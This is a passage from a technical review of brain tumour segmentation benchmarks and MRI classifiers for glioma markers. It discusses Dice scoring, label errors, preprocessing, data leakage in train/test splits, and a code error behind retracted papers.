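| 2 | RC-aware nnU-Net | 0.871 ± 0.279 | 0.871 ± 0.274 |
| 3 (tied) | MIST | 0.840 ± 0.313 | 0.835 ± 0.311 |
| 3 (tied) | EGASegNet | 0.826 ± 0.326 | 0.829 ± 0.320 |

A scan from before treatment has no cavity, so a program scores 1 for correctly marking none. Including these scores in the average makes cavities look easier to outline than they are. On the leaderboard, RC-aware nnU-Net scored 0.691 for cavities in post-treatment scans. Averaging 188 such scans with 219 pre-treatment scans that each scored 1 would raise the result to 0.857.

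The standard deviation (SD) describes how much scores vary between patients. To judge a gap between two programs, a reader needs the margin of error of the difference:

margin = 1.96 × √(s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂) / √n

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations and n is the number of patients. The correlation r measures how much the two programs tend to do well and badly on the same patients. It matters because a scan that is hard for one program is usually hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out when the programs are compared.

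The top two programs differ by 0.018 in cavity Dice. With n = 800, the margin of sampling error is 0.026 if r is 0, 0.019 if r is 0.5 and 0.012 if r is 0.8. The difference exceeds the margin only if r is above about 0.54, which is plausible, but the published table does not include r. The runner-up leads MIST by 0.031, which exceeds the margin even if r is 0.

Averaged over four regions, the winner scored 0.842 and the runner-up 0.831. The runner-up scored 0.788 for enhancing tumour, 0.871 for cavity, 0.792 for core and 0.872 for whole tumour. Its developers also compared RC-aware nnU-Net with an ordinary nnU-Net on 315 held-out post-treatment cases, resampling those cases 200,000 times. The 95% interval for the difference extended about 0.015 either side of its centre. With 800 cases, that margin would shrink to about 0.009. If the difference between the top two programs varies by a similar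 amount from patient to patient, the winner's lead just exceeds sampling error, so it is small but probably not due to chance.

### Results in other populations

BraTS-Africa contains glioma scans from sub-Saharan Africa. Auto3DSeg won its 2023 task, with hidden-test scores of 0.790 for the enhancing tumour, 0.884 for the core and 0.914 for the whole tumour. These average 0.863, although the paper reports 0.850. Both figures are higher than the 0.824 for the main adult glioma test, but they do not show that a program trained elsewhere will work in Africa, because Myronenko and colleagues trained their adult glioma models further on African cases.

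Truong and colleagues' program had no such training and did worse on BraTS-Africa than on BraTS 2020. The patients differ too. Myronenko and colleagues point out that many African patients are diagnosed late and that hospitals often have older scanners. Poor images make outlining harder, but late diagnosis may raise scores, because Dice tends to rise with tumour size. Faanes and colleagues found that their program struggled with tumours below about 1 ml.

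Small test sets add more uncertainty. *Training Beyond Convergence* reports a lesion-wise whole-tumour score of 0.880 on 35 African validation cases, with a standard deviation of 0.208. The margin of error is about 0.07, so a model that scored 0.85 or 0.91 might be equally good.

The BraTS-GoAT task tests how well segmentation models generalise across tumour types and populations. *Assessing nnU-Net Generalization across Brain Tumor Populations in BraTS-GoAT 2026* (Kirscher, Metzger and colleagues, 2026) reports results for one nnU-Net. The training set had 1,351 cases of adult glioma, meningioma and metastasis. The validation set added two groups absent from the training set, African patients with glioma and children with brain tumours. The model averaged 0.906 on 271 held-out cases from the training populations and 0.831 on 450 validation cases. The drop (95% interval 0.052 to 0.098) was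 largest for the tumour core (0.092) and smallest for the whole tumour (0.046).

Both figures are original Dice, so lesion-wise scoring cannot explain this drop. The population is a likely cause, but Kirscher and colleagues could not confirm it because the organisers did not reveal which group each validation case came from. The mix of tumour types may also have changed, and the organisers' software may calculate scores slightly differently. The drop in the unfamiliar groups could be larger than the average drop. It would be 0.15 if those groups made up half the validation cases and the other half scored as well as before.

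### How much new methods add to nnU-Net

A new method needs to beat a well-tuned standard program on the same cases. For BraTS, that program is usually nnU-Net. Isensee, Jäger and colleagues adapted it for BraTS and won the 2020 edition, scoring 0.890 for the whole tumour, 0.851 for the core and 0.820 for the enhancing tumour (*nnU-Net for Brain Tumor Segmentation*, 2020). These scores can't be compared directly with later winning scores, some of which are lower, because they are original Dice on different patients.

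Ferreira and colleagues provide a fairer comparison across years, using original Dice on the same 219 validation cases. The 2021 winner averaged 0.884, the 2022 winner 0.882 and one of their own 2023 combinations 0.885. Recent tests of changes to nnU-Net mostly show small gains as well:

| Change to nnU-Net | Cases | Change in average Dice |
|---|---|---|
| Three models, two trained with artificial tumours (2025 winner) | 407 validation | +0.004 |
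| The same three models | 430 held-out training | 0.000 |
| Five models instead of one | 450 GoAT validation | +0.001 |
| A larger network with a different encoder | 450 GoAT validation | −0.003 |
| Training adapted to scans without a cavity (2025 runner-up) | 315 held-out post-treatment | +0.042 |

Jain and colleagues give no confidence interval for their gain over nnU-Net. They report significance tests for deleting small regions, but the published values fit a test on six averages, one for each tumour region, rather than on 430 patients. Such a test cannot show whether the benefit would recur in new patients. Kirscher and colleagues compared the programs patient by patient and found no clear improvement in Dice from using five models or the larger network.

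The runner-up's gain is the exception, with a 95% interval of 0.028 to 0.057. The method addresses a specific weakness of an ordinary nnU-Net trained on both kinds of scan, which has to learn about cavities from a dataset in which many scans cannot have one. For pre-treatment scans, the same team used a different training method, chosen with the help of the leaderboard, where it raised the enhancing-tumour score from 0.801 to 0.817 and the core score from 0.832 to 0.846. The improvement did not carry over when they later tested the method on 274 held-out cases, where it averaged 0.871 over three regions, slightly below the 0.877 of an ordinary nnU-Net.

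The problem extends beyond BraTS. More than 80% of medical imaging papers that introduce a method claim that it outperforms earlier ones. By one Bayesian estimate, the probability that such a claim is false exceeds 5% in 53% of segmentation papers and 86% of classification papers. This means that about half the segmentation papers offer weaker evidence than the usual 5% standard would require, not that half their claims are false.

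### What a mask score means for a molecular classifier

Many molecular classifiers use a segmentation mask to find and measure the tumour. A high Dice score on similar patients shows that the mask covers roughly the right area, but not that this area contains any sign of the tumour's molecular type.

Masks with equal Dice scores can also give a classifier different measurements. For a tumour of 1,000 voxels, a mask that covers 818 of them and no healthy voxels scores 0.90. A mask that covers all 1,000 and adds 222 healthy voxels also scores 0.90. The second mask is 49% larger, which would affect a classifier that uses tumour volume.

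Segmentation errors may be more common in one molecular class than another. In the worst tenth of Kirscher and colleagues' results, the median volume of enhancing tumour was 1.0 ml, against 18.7 ml in the other cases. Lower-grade gliomas often enhance little or not at all, and many have an IDH mutation. A program with a high average score could therefore make most of its mistakes on the tumours that an IDH classifier has to recognise.

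Cleaning up masks for the competition can make this worse. Jain and colleagues deleted patches of enhancing tumour smaller than 100 voxels from pre-treatment scans. A tumour whose only enhancing patch was 80 voxels would then appear not to enhance, even if the deletions improved the average segmentation score. Researchers can measure the effect of such errors by running the classifier on the same patients, once with the reference masks and once with the automatic ones, and comparing the AUCs.

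## How segmentation data become inputs to a molecular classifier

Before a molecular classifier receives a scan, software aligns, resamples and trims the images, and a mask often determines which voxels the classifier uses. Converting the laboratory result into a label also discards detail. These steps can remove traces of the marker or add information unrelated to it.

### From hospital scan to standard image

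Hospitals store MRI scans in DICOM, the standard format for medical images, with a header that describes the patient, scanner and settings. Baid and colleagues convert the scans to NIfTI, a simpler research format. The conversion drops the header. This protects patients' privacy but also removes the scanner details a researcher would need to check whether a classifier had learned to recognise scanners.

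The organisers then put all images in the same orientation and align them to SRI24, an atlas of the normal adult brain. Each coordinate then refers to roughly the same place in every patient's brain, so a classifier can use the tumour's location. The alignment is less accurate near a large tumour because the tumour pushes tissue aside. Astaraki, Lazzeroni and Toma-Dasu (2026), in *A comprehensive evaluation of MRI-based radiogenomics and prognosis prediction in glioma*, needed an extra alignment step to estimate how much of each of 32 brain structures a tumour occupied.

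Resampling to 1 mm turns the 30 slices into about 150. The software calculates the new slices from their neighbours, so the image gains no detail and is smoother in one direction than a scan with thin slices. A texture measurement will partly reflect this smoothness, and therefore the hospital's scanning protocol. Finally, a neural network removes the skull and face. If it also removes tumour tissue, that tissue will be missing from the classifier's input.

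MRI brightness has no fixed unit, and none of these steps puts it on a common scale. Researchers therefore have to normalise it themselves, for example by subtracting each scan's average brightness and dividing by its standard deviation. This makes the scales comparable but leaves differences in noise and contrast between scanners.

### Two versions of the same scans

The 2021 segmentation task used the standardised images. For the MGMT task, the organisers released a different version of the same patients' scans. Baid and colleagues had already removed the skull from these scans, although papers often call them "raw". The team aligned each standardised image back to the original hospital scan and converted it to DICOM. This restored the original orientation and slice spacing but interpolated the image a second time.

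| | Segmentation task | MGMT task |
|---|---|---|
| File format | NIfTI | DICOM |
| Skull | Removed | Removed |
| Alignment to SRI24 | Yes | No |
| Orientation | The same for all scans | Axial, coronal or sagittal |
| Slice thickness | 1 mm | 0.43 to 6 mm |
| Slices per sequence | The same for all scans | 15 to 514 |

The slice thicknesses come from *MGMT promoter methylation status prediction using MRI scans?* (Saeed, Ridzuan and colleagues, 2023), and the slice counts come from *Unimodal vs. multimodal deep learning for non-invasive MGMT promoter methylation prediction* (Oulia, Charton and colleagues, 2026). Oulia and colleagues describe the MGMT files as aligned and resampled to 1 mm, but this is inconsistent with the slice counts they report. Both teams excluded the same three patients because of problems with their images.

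These differences can easily cause mistakes. Saeed and colleagues show one patient whose scans are a coronal FLAIR, two axial T1 images and a sagittal T2. A program that simply stacked the four would combine voxels from different parts of the brain. Taking the 32 middle slices of every scan is also risky, because they cover about 14 mm of the head at the smallest slice spacing and 192 mm at the largest.

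Images rotated to another plane still lack the detail missing from the original scan. In *Optimizing Prediction of MGMT Promoter Methylation from MRI Scans using Adversarial Learning*, Das (2022) rotated an axial scan with 33 slices to the coronal plane and got a blurred image, while a sagittal scan with 274 slices stayed clear. Das dropped the plain T1 images for this reason and trained a network to generate missing slices in the other sequences. These slices are estimated from their neighbours, so they add no new evidence about the tumour.

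Saeed and colleagues tested whether flaws in how they prepared the MGMT files had lowered their classifiers' scores. They trained three sizes of ResNet, a common image-recognition network, on both versions of the scans. For contrast-enhanced T1 and FLAIR, the cross-validated AUC averaged 0.60 on the MGMT files and 0.58 on the standardised ones. Poor preparation of the MGMT files is therefore unlikely to explain these networks' low scores.

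### What a mask passes on

The segmentation and MGMT classification tasks use the same patient numbers, so researchers can combine the masks from the first with the labels from the second. *Novel Local Radiomic Bayesian Classifiers for Non-Invasive Prediction of MGMT Methylation Status* (2021) matched 577 of the 585 patients with a public label this way.

To make the 2021 reference masks, Baid and colleagues first merged automatic masks from three programs trained on BraTS 2020. Each mask then went to one volunteer for correction and to senior neuroradiologists, who approved it or sent it back. Because only one person corrected each mask, the data do not show how much experts would have disagreed. The typical errors that Baid and colleagues list for automatic masks include blood vessels marked as enhancing tumour and patches of damaged white matter marked as part of the tumour. Such patches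 usually come from disease of the small blood vessels, so the patient's age or vascular health could affect the predictions of a classifier that relies on uncorrected masks.

Researchers use masks in three main ways, and each can reveal the tumour's size or shape:

- **Cropping** keeps a box around the tumour. The box shows how large the tumour is unless the researcher resizes all boxes to the same dimensions.
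- **Masking** sets every voxel outside the tumour to zero. The outline remains visible even if the brightness inside it contains no useful information.
- **Radiomic features** are numbers calculated from the voxels inside the mask. They describe brightness, texture and usually shape.

In *Prediction of MGMT Methylation Status of Glioblastoma using Radiomics and Latent Space Shape Features*, Pálsson, Cerri and Van Leemput (2021) gave their classifier an explicit description of tumour shape. They obtained this description by training a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers from which it can rebuild the input.

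Das calculated 39 features and kept the seven that gave the highest accuracy. Three were the coordinates of the tumour's centre, and three were its volume, surface area and sphericity. The seventh, the total energy of the FLAIR signal, also grows with volume. The classifier therefore relied almost entirely on the tumour's position, size and roundness, and its AUC was 0.55. The scans had no common template, so the coordinates could also depend on how each hospital set up its scans.

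A classifier can legitimately use tumour size or location if methylated tumours really differ in them. But a paper that claims a network detects a subtle pattern inside the tumour should also report how well volume, shape and location alone predict the marker.

*Radiomics-based models to predict IDH mutation status and prognosis in gliomas* cites evidence that shape features are the most reproducible when the tumour outline changes, and complex texture features among the least. The segmentation method may also affect how many IDH-mutant tumours a classifier detects. The meta-analysis *Diagnostic performance of deep learning for predicting glioma isocitrate dehydrogenase* found that classifiers detected 72% of them in studies without segmentation, 77% with manual masks, 80% with automatic masks and 85% with semi-automatic masks. However, these figures come from different studies with different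 patients, and only four studies used semi-automatic masks.

Saeed and colleagues tried cropping to the tumour and got AUCs of 0.55 and 0.53 on a held-out fifth of their patients. With about 117 test patients, the margin of error is around 0.10, so these results neither support cropping nor rule out a small benefit.

### The 2025 study of segmentation quality

In *Radiomics and Deep Learning Interplay for Predicting MGMT Methylation in Glioblastoma*, Lizzi, Saponaro and colleagues (2025) compared two sets of masks on the same patients from the UPenn-GBM collection, which has automatic masks and, for some patients, expert-corrected versions.

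The main analysis covered 258 patients, with 15 methylated and 15 unmethylated tumours set aside for testing. Most classifiers did about as well as chance. On three of the four sequences, an image network did better on the whole scan than on the masked tumour. For plain T1, the AUC was 0.68 on the whole scan and 0.49 on the masked tumour. With 30 test patients, though, the margin of error for one AUC is about 0.2.

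Lizzi and colleagues then compared the masks on 55 patients, 20 of whom had methylated tumours. They extracted brightness and texture features, but not shape, and trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They tested it on a random 15% of the patients, about eight people, for 20 combinations of MRI sequence and tumour region.

| AUC, mean ± SD | Expert-corrected masks | Automatic masks |
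|---|---|---|
| All 20 combinations | 0.64 ± 0.17 | 0.53 ± 0.19 |
| Whole tumour | 0.77 ± 0.02 | 0.47 ± 0.20 |

They report both differences as statistically significant and suggest that segmentation quality may explain why published MGMT results vary so much.

The test set is too small to support this. Eight patients might include three methylated and five unmethylated tumours, which gives only 15 methylated-unmethylated pairs for calculating the AUC. Reversing the ranking of one pair would change the AUC by 0.07, and the margin of error around an AUC of 0.77 would be nearly 0.4. The significance test also treats the 20 combinations as independent, although they share the same few patients. The corrected masks did better in 12 of the 20 combinations, but 20 tosses of a fair coin would give at least 12 heads a quarter of the time.

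The two versions of the whole-tumour mask were nearly identical, with an average Dice score of 0.94, yet the AUC differed by 0.30. For the enhancing tumour, the Dice score was only 0.22, which is surprisingly low given that the experts had started from the automatic masks. One possible cause is that the two sets number the tumour regions differently. The comparison is worth repeating on more patients, but it does not establish that better masks improve MGMT prediction.

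### How the MGMT result becomes a label

Baid and colleagues describe two of the laboratory tests behind the BraTS 2021 labels. One was pyrosequencing, where an average above 10% counted as methylated. The other examined 17 sites in the promoter. They give its cut-off as "2% or more" of these sites, but one site is already about 6% of the 17, so they probably meant two sites.

Some tumours' methylation labels depend on the choice of cut-off. *Bisulfite profiling of the MGMT promoter and comparison with routine testing* (Tierling, Jürgens-Wemheuer and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers have proposed cut-offs of 7%, 8% and 10% for pyrosequencing. A tumour at 9% would be methylated under the first two and unmethylated under the third. The yes-or-no label doesn't show this dependence, and it is the same for a tumour at 11% as for one at 70%.

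Different tests on the same tumour can also disagree:

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two versions of methylation-specific PCR (Tierling and colleagues) | 58 of 80 tumours (72.5%) |
| Methylation-specific PCR and pyrosequencing (*Pyrosequencing versus methylation-specific PCR for assessment of MGMT methylation*) | 84.3% |
| A newer test, EpiDirect, and each of four others (Németh, Selignow and colleagues, 2026) | 88.6% to 94.3% of 35 tumours |

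Methylation-specific PCR copies DNA only if particular sites are methylated, so it gives a yes-or-no result directly. *EpiDirect enables rapid bisulfite-free MGMT promoter methylation testing in IDH-wildtype glioblastoma* found that all five tests agreed on 30 of the 35 tumours. Most disagreements involved results close to a cut-off. In one tumour, however, a piece of DNA was missing where two of the tests needed to attach, and both gave an unmethylated result. *Variant allelic frequencies of driver mutations can identify gliomas* suggests that samples with few tumour cells may also cause errors.

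No test is an accepted gold standard, so these figures do not directly give an error rate. If the two tests in each comparison were wrong equally often and independently, the 27.5% disagreement in the first comparison would mean that each test was wrong for about 16% of tumours, and the 15.7% disagreement in the second would mean that each was wrong for about 9%.

### How wrong labels limit the AUC

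Suppose 10% of the labels in each class are wrong, and a perfect classifier ranks every truly methylated tumour above every truly unmethylated one. Now pick one tumour labelled methylated and one labelled unmethylated:

- Both labels are right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of such pairs, and the classifier ranks all of these correctly.
- One label is wrong in 18% of pairs. Both tumours then belong to the same true class, so the ranking matches the labels half the time, which adds 9%.
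- Both labels are wrong in 1% of pairs, and the correct ranking counts as a mistake.

The highest AUC that anyone could expect to measure is therefore 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private AUC Computation in Vertical Federated Learning*, use a general formula, which can be rearranged as:

measured AUC = (1 − α − β) × true AUC + (α + β)/2

Here α is the share of tumours labelled methylated that are really unmethylated, and β is the share labelled unmethylated that are really methylated. With 10% errors in both classes, a true AUC of 0.70 would be measured as 0.66. With 16% errors in both, it would be measured as 0.64, and a perfect classifier would score 0.84.

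By the same formula, label errors cannot explain why a true AUC of 0.90 would appear as 0.60, because 37.5% of the labels would have to be wrong, far more than the comparisons between tests suggest. The formula assumes that errors are unrelated to how the tumour looks, and it covers only the test labels. Wrong labels in the training data can make the classifier itself worse. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) shows that, with a suitable training objective, such errors do not change which classifier is best, so enough training patients could make up for them.

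### When the label reveals the hospital

The share of methylated tumours differs between collections. Among patients with a known result, Astaraki and colleagues count 73% in UCSF-PDGM, 44% in UPenn-GBM and 52% in the BraTS MGMT data. Some of the gap arises because the UCSF collection includes many IDH-mutant tumours, which are more often methylated. Different tests and cut-offs may explain some of the rest.

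A classifier could exploit this gap. Chen and colleagues count up to 247 of the 585 labelled BraTS patients as coming from UCSF, which used one model of scanner. Suppose 65% of the 247 had methylated tumours. A program that classified every UCSF tumour as methylated and every other tumour as unmethylated would be right for 161 of the 307 methylated tumours (52%) and 192 of the 278 unmethylated ones (69%). Its AUC would be the average of these two shares, 0.61, about what Saeed and colleagues' networks achieved.

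The AUC depends on the true proportion of these 247 patients who have methylated tumours. It would be 0.56 at 60% and 0.67 at 73%. The calculation does not show that any published classifier relies on recognising the hospital. Researchers can check for this by calculating the AUC separately within each hospital, where recognising the hospital gives no advantage.

### When the segmentation model has seen the test patients

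Suppose a researcher trains a segmentation program on all 1,251 public cases, uses it to outline the tumours of patients with MGMT labels, and then cross-validates a classifier on those outlines. Although the classifier never trains on its test patients, the segmentation program has trained on their expert masks and will probably outline their tumours better than a new patient's. Testing the classifier on better masks than it would get in a hospital can inflate its score.

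Djebbara, Møller and colleagues (2026) call this "mask-quality leakage" in *Association between preoperative MRI radiomic features and methylation-defined phenotypes*, a study of pituitary tumours. They had 81 patients with suitable scans and excluded seven whose tumours they had used to train their segmentation model. They explain why keeping these patients would inflate the results but do not measure by how much.

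Das's work has the same weakness. The segmentation model was trained on 369 cases from BraTS 2020, and Das then applied it to the 2021 MGMT patients, some of whom had very likely been in the earlier edition. The AUC was 0.55, so any inflation was probably small.

A similar problem arises when a classifier starts from a network that was already trained on images of the test patients. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease* (2019) calls this "biased transfer learning". Saeed and colleagues trained a network on BraTS 2020 without labels, then on the 2021 MGMT data. They say they used two datasets to avoid leakage, but the two probably share patients.

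Nobody appears to have measured how much a molecular classifier's score is inflated when the segmentation model was trained on some of the same patients. *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic*, a 2026 review, cites measurements for other kinds of leakage, such as choosing features before splitting the data, but none for this kind.

The effect is limited because the segmentation model does not use the molecular labels. If neither the images nor the masks contain information about the marker, more accurate masks cannot raise the expected AUC above 0.5. The one exception is that unusually accurate masks could themselves help predict the label if the patients in the segmentation training set came mostly from hospitals with many methylated tumours.

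Measuring the leak would require two sets of automatic masks for the 577 patients. For the first set, a researcher would divide the patients into five groups and outline the tumours in each group with a model trained only on the other four. For the second, a single model trained on all the patients would outline all their tumours. The researcher would then run the same classifier, with the same splits, on both sets, and the difference in AUC would estimate the inflation. Running the classifier a third time, on the reference masks, would repeat Lizzi and colleagues' comparison on about ten times as many patients.

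## Finding leaks in the split and the code

Most of the leaks researchers have found in tumour classification are simpler than leakage through a segmentation model, and an author can check for them without collecting data from new patients.

| Leak | Example |
|---|---|
| Scoring on training cases | The code loads the wrong list and tests a classifier on the patients it learned from |
| Splitting by slice | Slice 70 of a tumour goes into training and slice 71 into the test set |
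| Selecting features before the split | A researcher picks the ten features that best separate all the patients, then holds some of those patients out |
| Balancing classes before the split | A researcher copies unmethylated patients to even out the classes, and copies of one patient land on both sides |
| Tuning on the test set | A researcher saves the network after every round of training and reports the version with the best test score |

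Selecting features before splitting the data can inflate the test score, even if the classifier itself never trains on a test patient. Suppose a researcher calculates 1,000 features for 100 patients, half of them with methylated tumours, and every feature is random noise. The ten features that best match the labels will each have a correlation of about 0.3 with them by chance. A classifier that adds up these ten, each with the appropriate sign, will have an AUC of about 0.9 in cross-validation, because the researcher used the held-out patients' labels to choose the features. If the researcher repeats the selection within each training group, the AUC falls to about 0.5.

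Copying patients to balance the classes before splitting the data can put the same patient in both the training and test groups. In a dataset with 163 methylated and 84 unmethylated tumours, copying each unmethylated patient once makes the classes almost equal. But if the researcher then divides the cases at random into five groups for cross-validation, about 80% of the unmethylated cases in each test group will also appear in the training data. Splitting first and copying only within the training group avoids this.

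### A code error behind four papers

A group at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas reported accuracies above 90% for all three glioma markers from the T2 image alone. The scans and molecular labels came from TCIA and TCGA, which also supplied many BraTS patients. For IDH mutation, Bangalore Yogananda, Shah and colleagues (2019) reported 97.1% accuracy and an AUC of 0.98 in 214 patients. The British Library now lists that paper as *Retraction to*, followed by the original title. In 2020 the group reported 93% accuracy for 1p/19q codeletion. *MRI-Based Deep-Learning Method for Determining Glioma MGMT Promoter Methylation Status* (Yogananda, Shah and colleagues, 2021) reported 94.7% accuracy in 247 patients.

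Yogananda and colleagues describe a sound design in their MGMT paper. They divided the patients into three sets, which took turns as training data, validation data for monitoring the training, and held-out test data. The network learned from small 3D blocks cut from each scan, and they state that they kept all blocks from one patient in the same set to prevent leakage. They also point out that two earlier MGMT studies, which worked on single slices, might have put slices of the same tumour in different sets.

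In *Errata* (2023), Nalawade, Yu and colleagues explain that a Python error in the three-fold cross-validation tested the networks on the training cases instead of the held-out ones. They were correcting the group's 2022 paper in the *Journal of Medical Imaging*, which used their three classifiers to study the effect of patients moving in the scanner.

| Marker | Original accuracy | Corrected accuracy |
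|---|---|---|
| IDH mutation | 97% | 67% |
| 1p/19q codeletion | 93% | 80% |
| MGMT methylation | 95% | 75% |

The error also changed the 2022 paper's conclusions about motion. The original version reported that a network for removing motion artefacts raised IDH accuracy to 99% on unspoiled images and kept it at 97% until 92% of the image data was corrupted. In the corrected version, accuracy on unspoiled images rises only from 67% to 69%, a difference of about four people in a group of 214 patients.

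*Neuro-Oncology* retracted the IDH paper over the error, while *Neuro-Oncology Advances* kept the 1p/19q paper and published a corrigendum. In it, Bangalore Yogananda, Shah and colleagues (2023) report an accuracy of 81.0% and an AUC of 0.78, and write that the new results, "while encouraging, do not outperform other reported methods".

Yogananda and colleagues reported the error in their MGMT paper to the *American Journal of Neuroradiology* on 22 August 2022. In an expression of concern, the journal explained that they were re-evaluating their accuracies on the correct test set and that the journal would then decide on further action, such as an erratum. The paper's library record lists two follow-up notices, from November 2022 and January 2023, but gives only their page numbers, so it does not show whether the journal finally corrected or retracted the paper.

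### What remains of the MGMT result

In the original MGMT study, 163 of the 247 tumours were methylated, so always predicting "methylated" would be right for 66% of patients. The network's corrected accuracy of 75% is nine percentage points higher. If the corrected test used the same 247 patients, the margin of error is about five percentage points, so the difference is probably not due to chance.

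That doesn't mean the network found a sign of methylation. The 247 patients had a mixture of low-grade and high-grade gliomas, so a network could beat 66% by recognising IDH-mutant tumours, which are more often methylated. To rule this out, the group would have to report accuracy separately for tumours with and without an IDH mutation.

There may also be a second leak, which the erratum does not cover. Yogananda and colleagues started training the MGMT network from their IDH network, which had been trained on patients in the same two archives, and probably on many of the same patients. If the IDH network had memorised a test patient's tumour as IDH-mutant, the MGMT network would start with information suggesting that the tumour was methylated, even if the list of test cases were corrected.

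A reader in 2021 could have found one reason for suspicion in the published figures. Yogananda and colleagues wrote that their network surpassed the accuracy of tissue-based methods, but their labels also came from tissue. Comparisons between laboratory tests suggest that a typical test might be wrong for about 9% of tumours. If so, even a perfect classifier would match only about 91% of the labels. A network can exceed this limit by memorising wrong labels, which it can do only for patients in its training data. The argument isn't conclusive, because the TCGA labels may be more accurate than those in the comparisons.

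### Citations after the error

The group was the first to repeat the inflated figures. The introduction to its 2022 paper on movement quoted 97%, 93% and 95% as established results, and the erratum removed them.

Other researchers kept citing the MGMT study after the expression of concern. In October 2023, Saeed and colleagues cited it as showing that deep learning can predict methylation, although their own networks had an AUC of about 0.6. The MGMT study's library record lists more than 50 citing works, at least 15 of them from 2024 or 2025. Some may discuss the error, but lists of earlier results still included the original AUC of 0.93 in 2026.

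This can mislead a researcher whose method is correct. Someone who gets 70% accuracy for MGMT and believes others have reached 95% on similar scans may keep changing the network until the score rises. Anyone using an older result as a target should first look up the paper on the journal's own site, where corrections and retractions are usually linked, and check whether later papers by the same group give different numbers. *MRI-Based Deep Learning Method for Classification of IDH Mutation Status* (Bangalore Yogananda, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) describes a newer IDH classifier from the UT Southwestern group.

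### Slices from the same patient

A standardised BraTS scan has about 150 slices, and neighbouring slices look almost the same. If a researcher splits the slices at random into training and test sets, a network can recognise a tumour from training and repeat its label. The score then reflects how well the network recognises patients it has already seen, so it doesn't show how well the network would perform on new ones.

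Splitting slices at random almost always puts slices from the same patient in both the training and test sets. If a patient has 13 slices and 80% of all slices go into training, the chance that a given test slice has none of the patient's other 12 slices in training is 0.2¹², or about four in a billion.

The remedy is to assign whole patients, rather than slices, to each side of the split. *Classification of brain tumor isocitrate dehydrogenase status using MRI and deep learning* (2019) did this with 260 TCIA patients. Its network classified 90.5% of slices correctly but only 83.8% of patients, which shows why a paper should report results per patient. The slice score included slices without any tumour, which are probably easier to classify. Even the per-patient figure is well above the corrected 67% in the UT Southwestern erratum, so the correction is weak evidence about whether MRI can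 reveal an IDH mutation.

*Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* measured the effect of splitting data by slice rather than by patient. It used a public collection outside BraTS, with 3,064 slices from 233 patients who had a glioma, a meningioma or a pituitary tumour. The study trained four networks twice, once with each patient's slices kept together and once with the slices split at random. The two splits were matched for the number of slices and the mix of tumour types in each group.

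| Network | Balanced accuracy, split by patient | Balanced accuracy, split by slice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.939 | 0.982 | 0.043 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.925 | 0.971 | 0.046 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.925 | 0.967 | 0.042 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.946 | 0.977 | 0.032 |

The gain of 0.043 removes about 70% of ResNet50's errors. The random split also made the networks' confidence look more trustworthy. For ResNet50, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.032 to 0.003. The collection contained no exact duplicates, so a search for copied images would have missed the problem.

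The study could not establish how much of the gain came from recognising individual patients. A further experiment kept the test slices fixed and added to the training data either other slices from the test patients or slices from different patients with the same tumour type. Only one of five planned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The random split may also help by giving the network examples from almost all 233 patients, which show how each scanner's images look.

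The inflation could be much larger for a molecular marker that is hard to see on the scan, because accuracy on new patients would start lower. These networks already identified about 94% of tumour types correctly in patients they had not trained on, which left little room for improvement. In the UT Southwestern case, testing on patients who were also in the training data raised IDH accuracy by 30 percentage points.

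### Duplicates and file headers in Kaggle collections

Other audits have examined non-BraTS brain tumour collections on Kaggle, a website for datasets and competitions. These collections consist of single slices labelled as glioma, meningioma, pituitary tumour or no tumour, and published accuracies on them often exceed 98%.

In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) audited the most widely used collection, Nickparvar, which merges three older ones. They shrank every image to 64 × 64 pixels and calculated the correlation between each test image and every training image. Of the 1,600 official test images, 460 (28.8%) had a near-duplicate in the training set, with a correlation of at least 0.98. At a stricter threshold of 0.995, 432 still did, so the result hardly depends on the choice of threshold.

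Brain scans look so alike that the typical test image had a correlation of 0.92 with its closest match in training. A duplicate search therefore needs a control, and Vangala and colleagues used a chest X-ray collection in which they had found no copied files. Their correlation test flagged none of its test images, but a perceptual hash, a common type of image fingerprint, wrongly flagged 93% of them.

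The audit also found patients who appeared in both the training and test sets. Vangala and colleagues could trace only 201 of the test images to a patient, but for 192 of them (95.5%) the training set contained another slice from the same person. Kaggle collections overlap with each other, as BraTS does with its sources. For example, about 83% of the images in the SARTAJ collection are also in the Nickparvar collection.

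They then trained a simple model on only the image dimensions, the file size and technical details of how each file had been saved, with no part of the scan itself. This header-only model distinguished images with a tumour from those without at a balanced accuracy of 0.959, compared with 0.989 for the best image network. It worked because most of the images without a tumour came from a different source and had a different file format. With all four classes, it scored 0.652, where guessing would give 0.25.

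The image networks have no access to file headers, so their scores must come from something else. But images from different sources also differ in brightness, framing and traces of earlier resizing, all of which a network can detect. A score of 0.989 on this collection could therefore come from recognising either the tumours or the image sources.

### Why a stable score does not clear a dataset

When Vangala and colleagues removed the 460 near-duplicates from the test set, the average balanced accuracy of nine networks rose by 0.009, and the best network stayed at 0.950. They had expected scores to drop. A researcher who ran only this test might conclude that the near-duplicates had done no harm and the dataset was sound.

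Removing duplicates leaves 1,140 images. Many of them probably still come from patients who are also in the training set, and their source still gives a clue to the label, so the score can stay high for reasons unrelated to tumours.

The test cannot even rule out an effect of the duplicates themselves, because they may be harder or easier than the other images. Suppose a network that had never seen the duplicated images would classify 90% of them correctly, compared with 95% of the others. If memorising the duplicates raises that 90% to 95%, the score is 95% with or without them, even though the leak added 1.4 percentage points to the score on the full test set.

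Vangala and colleagues tried to check this with two models that had not trained on any of the collections, one made for biomedical images and one general-purpose. The biomedical model's accuracy was 0.035 higher on the duplicated images than on the rest, but the general-purpose model's was 0.101 lower. They doubt that memorisation mattered much, partly because their networks relied on areas outside the brain to about the same extent for duplicated and other images (29% and 28%).

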